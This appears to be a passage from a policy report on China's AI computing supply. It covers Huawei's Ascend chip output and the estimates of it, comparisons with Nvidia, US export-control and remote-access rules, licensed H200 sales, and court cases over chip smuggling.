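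Only 16% of these chips would use Chinese-made HBM. The smuggling figures are especially weak. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative. Yield also matters more for the total than for the HBM chips alone. At a 5% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would give about 670,000 finished chips, too few for the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table.

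### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

The table takes Huawei's published plans from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* and most of Nvidia's specifications from Epoch AI. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, here with four-bit numbers. Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, in both directions combined.

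| Chip | Availability | Petaflops (4-bit) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Link speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 | 279 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 35 | 288 | 22 | 3.6 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 2 | 144 | 4 | 2 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
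| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 | 8 |

In eight-bit calculations, which are common in training, Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It compares better on memory speed, which largely determines how fast a chip can generate text. The 950DT has half the memory speed of Nvidia's B300, but Epoch AI assumes it also costs half as much ($20,000 versus $40,000), so the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. At those prices, the B300 still offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar.

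The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. At its September 2026 conference, Huawei moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026). If Huawei keeps to that date, Nvidia's Rubin will be about nine times as powerful as Huawei's best chip in early 2027. But an earlier launch does not give Huawei more memory or factory capacity. Huawei did not explain at the conference how it would increase production, and it had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight component supply.

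To make up for its weaker chips, Huawei links 384 of them in its CloudMatrix system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. A larger Huawei system, with 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, is due in late 2026. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia rack planned for the same period. It would also have 114 times as many chips, so his figures imply that each Nvidia chip would be about 17 times as powerful as each Huawei chip.

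In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's larger system, data for distant chips passes through shared connections that can become congested. Engineers can reduce the congestion by keeping heavy traffic between neighbouring chips, and mixture-of-experts models may suit the design because Huawei can spread the experts over many chips. But Huawei has not published measurements of the whole network's speed under load. dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) reports that Huawei's newly announced Ascend 960 system has 4,096 chips, and quotes an analyst who noted that this was smaller than the configuration Huawei had outlined before.

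### What the output estimates count

Published figures for Huawei's output differ several-fold, partly because they count different things.

| Source and date | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department official, June 2025 | Not published | At most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 |
| IFP, October 2025 | Converts other analysts' chip counts into computing power | The equivalent of 40,000–146,000 B300s in 2025 and 62,000–160,000 in 2026 |
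| IDC, 2026 | Tracks shipments in China | More than 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Adds up the chips that each source of memory could support | 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026 |

The official was Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, who gave the figure to a House subcommittee. IDC's count for the first half of 2025 exceeds his ceiling for the whole year, and Epoch AI's estimate is four times as high. Kessler may still have been roughly right about how many chips China could make with its own dies. Huawei had obtained 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC through 2024 by evading US controls, according to IFP, enough for 1.45 million two-die chips before packaging losses. Huawei could assemble those chips in China without using any processor dies from SMIC.

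IFP is also the source of the widely repeated claim that Huawei makes only 1 to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States. The figure is for 2026 and compares total computing power, not numbers of chips. It sets Huawei's output alone against that of all American AI chip designers, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, wherever their chips are made. IFP put the American total at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, so its range for Huawei works out at 0.9 to 2.3% of that. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a Hudson Institute fellow, repeated the claim in June 2026, when the inputs to IFP's estimate were at least eight months old.

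Epoch AI's figure of just under 4% is about twice as high, partly because it compares Huawei with Nvidia only. IFP assumed that Nvidia accounts for 63% of American AI computing output. If that share is right, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be about 2.4% of the American total, just above the top of IFP's range. Neither percentage includes Cambricon and the other Chinese designers, which IFP thought might together produce half as much as Huawei.

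The remaining differences come mostly from assumptions about memory. IFP's range for 2026 comes from two 2025 forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected production bottlenecks to reduce Huawei's output to 62,000 B300-equivalents (about 235,000 H100-equivalents), while Bloomberg expected growth to 160,000 (about 606,000 H100-equivalents). Epoch AI's higher total includes 750,000 chips that use slower memory and so aren't limited by the HBM shortage. Counting each as half an H100 is accurate for raw computing power but overstates their performance on tasks that depend on memory speed.

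Shipment and revenue figures give mixed support to Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips. To reach it, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half of the year, 62% more than IDC counted in the first half. That is possible if the 950DT arrives on time. Huawei's revenue forecast is harder to reconcile with 1.5 million chips. The company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), which would be only $8,000 a chip. Cheaper models such as the 950PR probably lower the average, but Epoch AI's figure may also be too high.

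Output could fall after the foreign stockpile runs out, which Epoch AI expects to happen in 2026. Using only HBM from CXMT and XMC, Huawei would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's computing output through 2028, when it would make about one million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI separates the gap into two parts:

gap in computing output = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

For 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. For 2028 it is 11 × 9, or about 100. The first factor shrinks because Chinese memory makers supply more, while the second grows because Nvidia's chips improve. Huawei could receive far more memory in 2028 and still be far behind, because its chips get less performance from the same amount of memory.

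Analysts could greatly improve these estimates by buying Ascend 950s from several production dates and opening them to see whether SMIC and CXMT had replaced Huawei's foreign suppliers. By October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory, and IFP thought China might not yet have made such chips domestically in volume. Teardowns would not reveal the yield, which the agencies would have to learn from factory records or workers.

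### Software and training on domestic chips

Huawei's chips often perform worse in use than their specifications suggest. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and Huawei's alternative, CANN, is less mature. MERICS reported in 2025 that Ascend systems often crashed at random and did not recover, and that a model written for one Ascend chip could need major changes to run on the next. In training, thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks, so one failure can stop all of them. A chip running a finished model for customers is easier to replace.

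DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not get a training run to finish, according to Epoch AI. But DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, The Straits Times reports. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Training on Ascend is possible, however. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips, but it knows its own hardware better than any customer does. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that does not design Ascend chips, is a more interesting case. Its LongCat-2.0 is often named as a model trained on domestic hardware. To judge such a claim, an analyst would need to know which chips the developer used and whether they did the main training run. The analyst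 would also need to know who made the dies, because a model trained on 910Cs with TSMC dies would be little evidence of SMIC's ability to make them.

Leading Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia chips, but Huawei is trying to make it easier to switch to its own. It promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025, and the Ascend 950 supports a programming style closer to Nvidia's. Xu said in September 2026 that he expected many Chinese developers to start training on 950DT systems in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. If they do, their engineers will find faults that Huawei can fix, just as American labs have long found faults for Nvidia to fix.

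### Do export controls widen the gap or build a rival?

Feith argues that controls have worked best where China depends on a few foreign suppliers. Without EUV machines, SMIC cannot match TSMC's transistor density, and without Korean HBM, Huawei cannot use all the processors SMIC could make. He also argues that controls did not create China's drive for self-reliance. China's leaders wanted domestic chips before the current controls began, and China built dominant industries in solar panels, batteries and drones, where it faced no comparable restrictions.

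The controls on chipmaking equipment still have large gaps. In October 2025, IFP reported that ASML could sell most Chinese buyers the NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can make 7-nanometre-class processors and advanced HBM. Feith adds that Dutch and Japanese companies sell tools, parts and servicing that American companies are barred from selling. He supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to adopt the same limits and, if they refused, extend American rules to foreign machines that rely on American technology.

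The opposing argument is that restrictions give Chinese suppliers customers they would otherwise struggle to win. Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, and it expected growth of at least 60% in 2026. Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia chips strengthen the effect. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China. American Affairs, a US policy journal, describes two competing groups of Chinese equipment makers, one led by Huawei with thousands of affiliated companies.

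Sales growth does not show that these companies can replace the most advanced foreign machines. The same Global Times article praises a Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment lithography machine that has helped produce more than 10 million wafers, but it is a dry machine, which is less advanced than the immersion machines SMIC needs for AI processors. TSMC started 7-nanometre production in 2018, 15 years after ASML sold its first commercial immersion machine. A Chinese company could move faster by learning from existing designs, though IFP cites an analyst who doubts that China will gain a meaningful share of the immersion market within ten years.

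Huawei's most promising way around the restrictions is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. According to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), Huawei has mass-produced a phone chip this way and reports a 53.5% increase in transistor density. The controls do not cover most of the equipment for bonding the layers, so China can still import it. AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they run hotter and their larger dies are more likely to contain defects. Both layers must work, so at the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone-sized dies would work, but only 1 to 2% of stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Huawei plans its first Ascend AI chip with LogicFolding for 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits in 2028.

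The two cases are compatible because one is about China's position relative to Nvidia and the other is about the growth of China's chip industry. The evidence suggests that controls will keep China far behind in computing output through 2028. Their effect after 2030 is much less certain. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its output in 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but enough to train many large models.

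## What American computing power can Chinese firms lawfully buy or rent?

In early December 2026, Chinese firms can lawfully buy only small amounts of advanced American computing power, and they can rent much less than they could a month earlier. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington approved the sale of about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Very few had arrived by July, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. Chinese companies also rented chips in South-East Asia, including newer ones they could not buy. Since 19 November 2026, most large rentals of this kind have needed an American licence.

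### How the chip rules changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and issues the licences.

| Date | What Washington did | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips with both high computing power and fast links | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
| October 2023 | Replaced the link-speed test and extended the rules to Chinese companies abroad | Nvidia sold the H20, which had much less computing power |
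| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chipmakers lost a lawful supply of foreign memory |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | None; BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | H20 sales stopped |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Sales stayed low |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed sales of the H200 and similar chips, case by case | Many approvals, few deliveries |
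| November 2026 | Restricted large rentals in foreign data centres | Too early to measure |

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which combines speed and precision:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

BIS issued the rules of 7 October 2022 to limit China's ability to build advanced weapons and commit human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). The rules covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the computing power of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.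 DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so the slower links did not prevent a well-organised lab from building a strong model.

In October 2023 BIS replaced link speed with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Using it stops a manufacturer from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit. The main restriction covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more. A second tier covered weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or more.

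Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below all these limits. Its TPP is about 2,370 and its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. The H100 can be up to 6.69 times faster than the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. But the limits did not cover memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The H20 is therefore weak for training but quite good for generating text.

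John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, objected when the US government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. He argued that officials should compare the H20 with the best chip China can make in volume, which it clearly beat, rather than with the best American chips. He proposed a performance limit that would stay just ahead of what China can make. To apply such a limit, BIS would need a reliable estimate of Chinese production, but the published estimates differ several-fold.

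### The H200 decision and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. He said the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets the legal terms. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export such chips to China. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. In practice, the TPP limit separates Nvidia's Hopper generation from Blackwell. The H200, a Hopper chip with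 the same TPP as the H100, is below the limit, while the Blackwell B200, at about 36,000, is far above it. AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at 20,919.

The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
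- An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other countries.
- The sale must comply with the existing bans on military users and uses.

The first condition could become the tightest. Nvidia could send 880,000 H200s to China only after shipping 1.76 million to American customers. The allowance will grow more slowly as those customers move to newer chips.

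The easier licensing treatment for chips such as the H200 applies only to those installed in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country. In May 2026 BIS repeated that Chinese companies and their subsidiaries need a licence anywhere outside the United States (Tolomia, 2026).

### Approved, ordered and delivered

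On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records for these sales. Suppliers had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%.

| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' requests | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
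| Approved | 879,868 | by 11 May 2026 |
| Nvidia's planned shipments for first orders | 40,000–80,000 | plan reported in December 2025 |
| Delivered | none | by May 2026 |
| Delivered | "very few" | by July 2026 |

A request is weak evidence of an order, because a supplier can seek permission to sell more chips than its customers end up buying. The figure for first orders comes from a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, and it covers only what Nvidia planned to supply from existing stock. The delivery figures appear in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The first comes from Reuters reporting and the second from Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department, who told the committee that shipments had begun. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said only that it complies with the law.

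The approvals went mostly to well-known companies, as Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, and the committee's totals show:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none reported |

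BIS also approved 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. The listing is an official allegation about a company's ties and does not show that the company would have used these chips for military work.

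An H200 has the computing power of one H100, and an MI325X has that of about 1.3. If all the approved chips had been delivered, they would have supplied at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 production. Most of them never arrived, so an analyst who counted approvals as deliveries would roughly double the estimate of China's new supply from Huawei and the approved imports.

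### Beijing's limits on purchases

Chinese officials have also held back sales. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

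Beijing considered a more systematic limit for the H200. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* cites a report by The Information that China's economic planning commission and industry ministry held meetings to ask Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and for what. According to people at the meetings, officials were considering letting companies import the chips only if they also bought Chinese ones.

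Under a rule like that, buying Nvidia's chips would also create demand for Huawei's. If companies had to buy one Chinese chip for each H200, importing 880,000 H200s would require them to buy 880,000 domestic chips, well over half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The labs would get better hardware without Huawei losing its customers. Trump's argument that H200 sales would weaken Chinese chipmakers gave Beijing an obvious reason to attach such a condition.

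American testing and customer checks take time, which may explain why H200 deliveries started slowly. Nvidia stressed the "strict conditions" of its licences. Chinese officials may also have delayed or discouraged imports. The licence records end with the American approval, so they do not show whether this happened. To find out, the agencies would need the Chinese instructions to buyers or customs officers, or buyers' accounts of why they did not take the chips.

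### Renting chips in other countries

In a typical remote-access arrangement, a data-centre operator in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers, installs them there, and rents time on them to a Chinese lab while retaining ownership of the chips. The lab sends its code and data over the network and receives a trained model or answers.

Renting remote access to chips seemed lawful because export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone sends or transfers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company selling computing capacity was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes chips sitting in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

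From 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to another country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not mention rentals. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could indicate a prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Ordinary commercial training still appeared to be allowed. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict remote access (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

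The best public indication of the scale is that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips.

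The Johor figure measures data-centre capacity, not the number of chips. Suppose Chinese companies lease 65 megawatts of a 100-megawatt site. If they use it all for AI servers that need 1.5 kilowatts per Hopper chip, they can run about 43,000 chips. If AI servers use only a quarter of it and the rest runs shopping sites and video, they can run about 11,000. The chips could also be Blackwells, which are much faster. An analyst needs to know the share of capacity used by AI servers and the type of chip before converting a lease into H100-equivalents.

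There is less evidence on what particular labs rented. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. His allegation does not show whether Moonshot trained Kimi K3 there or whether the arrangement broke any rule in force at the time.

### The rules of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the departments disagreed about whether to issue it.

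#### Who needs a licence

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from certain countries. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

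| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A lab that stayed below the limit could still do useful work. At similar efficiency on 757 H100s, DeepSeek's main training run for V3 would take nearly five months instead of 54 days. But the larger V4-Pro would take well over a year, by which time competitors would have released several new models.

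A lab can't simply divide a large training run among several small rentals. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts sites that share resources or balance workloads as one site. But a company that only wants to serve customers could run separate copies of a finished model in unconnected centres.

The exporter must find out who uses the data centre and obtain the centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that acts as an intermediary by training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

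A data-centre operator also needs a licence if it starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies after installing the chips, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that centres which already provided such access have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide case by case.

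#### Exceptions and country licences

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The exporter must report the arrangement, and the system may not generate new content. ByteDance could therefore rent chips abroad to choose which videos people see, but could not use them to train a chatbot.

The rule's text does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. On the wording alone, a Chinese company could rent more computing power in Virginia than in Malaysia without a licence under this rule. American cloud companies' foreign data centres are not exempt.

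A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Recipients that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only companies that Washington has approved in advance. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says that BIS may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

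BIS also tightened the rules for foreign factories that make chips to Chinese designs. Otherwise, a Chinese company unable to buy or rent Nvidia's chips could have designed its own and had them made abroad.

#### Was large-scale renting ever lawful?

BIS now argues that some rentals were already illegal. It says exporters have needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. It has asked companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

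The two tests can give different results. If a Chinese lab rents 4,000 of a centre's 10,000 H100s, it uses only 40% of the computing power, but its 63 million TPP exceeds the new threshold. If it rents 600 of 1,000 H100s, it stays below the new threshold at 9.5 million TPP, but its 60% share of the computing power exceeds the 50% limit. By BIS's account, only the second arrangement needed a licence before November 2026.

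Lawyers doubt that the position was so clear. The earlier advice supported the opposite reading, and BIS had backed the remote-access bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale questions whether existing law authorises every part of the rule. A court could disagree with BIS, so an intelligence assessment should record how much compute Chinese firms have rented and treat the legality of those rentals separately.

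#### First effects

A report in The Standard from the news agency AFP says the restrictions have largely cut Chinese labs off from newer and more powerful chips. It quotes Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, who calls the industry's mood "worried". This evidence is early and thin. Existing data centres can still apply for licences until February, so some labs may be using the same rented chips as before. The restrictions should affect new shipments for Chinese customers first.

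The clearest sign of a real shortage would be labs delaying large models, raising prices, limiting use or moving training to Chinese chips. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei's chips, but Beijing's support for domestic hardware could also explain that choice.

### What the records can show

Licence files are the best evidence of what companies wanted and what the US government allowed. They list the supplier, buyer, product and quantity. The full files for the H200 should also contain the lists of remote users that the January rule requires. But a name on a licence does not prove who will use the chips. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said two companies named in Nvidia's applications were fake.

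Customs data come closer to measuring deliveries. They usually give the value, weight and country of a shipment, but AI servers can share a category with ordinary computers. The records also don't cover what happens after import, so a server that enters Malaysia lawfully looks the same in them whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese lab will rent it.

The H200 route should leave a better trail, because every chip has to pass through the United States and the government collects 25%. Receipts would give a direct estimate:

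chips delivered = money collected ÷ (25% × price per chip)

At an assumed price of $30,000, each H200 brings in $7,500. Delivering 10,000 chips would bring in $75 million, and delivering all 880,000 would bring in $6.6 billion. Officials with access to the receipts can easily tell those cases apart, even if they don't know the exact price.

Company accounts show whether the approvals led to sales. Nvidia's sales figures showed within months that its H20 business had collapsed, but the recorded place of sale may not be where the chips went. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the chips bought from Nvidia by Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for alleged diversion, went to other countries without entering Singapore. In Chinese companies' accounts, capital spending combines purchased chips with buildings and domestic hardware, while rented chips may appear only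 as part of a general bill for cloud services.

New disclosures could help the agencies track rentals. Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of American AI chips since July 2025, as The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reported. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Together with the records of customer checks that BIS now expects exporters to keep, these disclosures could link a shipment to a data centre and its tenants. The agencies would still need the operator's usage logs or a source inside the lab to learn whether a tenant trained a frontier model or ran a shopping site.

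## How are restricted chips diverted to China, and how many get through?

Smugglers usually get restricted chips into China by having a company in another country buy servers and pass them on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had arrived illegally by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Most of the known volume comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, and neither has gone to trial.

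### What the court cases describe

| Case | Amount alleged | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global (Texas) | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or nearly exported | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors charged two other men |
| Super Micro employees (New York) | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary, of which at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
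| Taiwanese server ring | 74 servers with B300 chips, worth nearly $40 million | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| Megaspeed (Singapore) | No official figure | Criminal investigation open, no charges; the firm denies wrongdoing |

#### The Super Micro employees

Prosecutors summarise the largest scheme in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. It concerns servers from Super Micro, a California company that builds computers around Nvidia's chips. According to the indictment of March 2026, the scheme had four steps:

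1. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, directed executives of a South-East Asian company to order servers. The court papers call this buyer Company-1.
2. The defendants and Company-1 prepared false records that named Company-1 as the final user.
3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1.
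4. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. They stopped some shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang then allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were dummies and the real servers were already in China.

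The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December 2025. Surveillance cameras filmed a broker, Willy Sun, and another man using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummy machines. Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. The dummies did not work, so switching on a few of them would have exposed the deception, but only counting boxes and reading labels might not have.

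Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, which would mean more than $1.25 billion worth, but they give a specific figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that Alibaba obtained the $510 million worth of servers. The Justice Department's summary does not name a Chinese buyer, and Alibaba has denied ever diverting restricted chips.

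Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. His testimony could show how many servers reached China and who received them. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

#### Texas and Taiwan

The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes false labels as well as false buyers. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. In related charges, prosecutors accuse Tom Gong, who owned a New York technology company, of having workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers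 allegedly listed the goods as generic computer parts.

The official total of $160 million includes attempted exports, so it overstates what arrived. The Wire China found in the court documents that Hsu ordered 2,400 chips from Lenovo for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 each. At that price, $160 million would buy about 6,900 chips. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that Hsu's plea agreement indicates reached China. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips during the operation.

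Taiwanese prosecutors in the port city of Keelung allege that a group obtained 130 servers with B300 chips, among Nvidia's most powerful, and got 74 of them into China. The declared destination was Japan. One of the nine defendants worked for Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports that the authorities came across the scheme while investigating drug smuggling, which suggests that chip inspections alone might have missed it.

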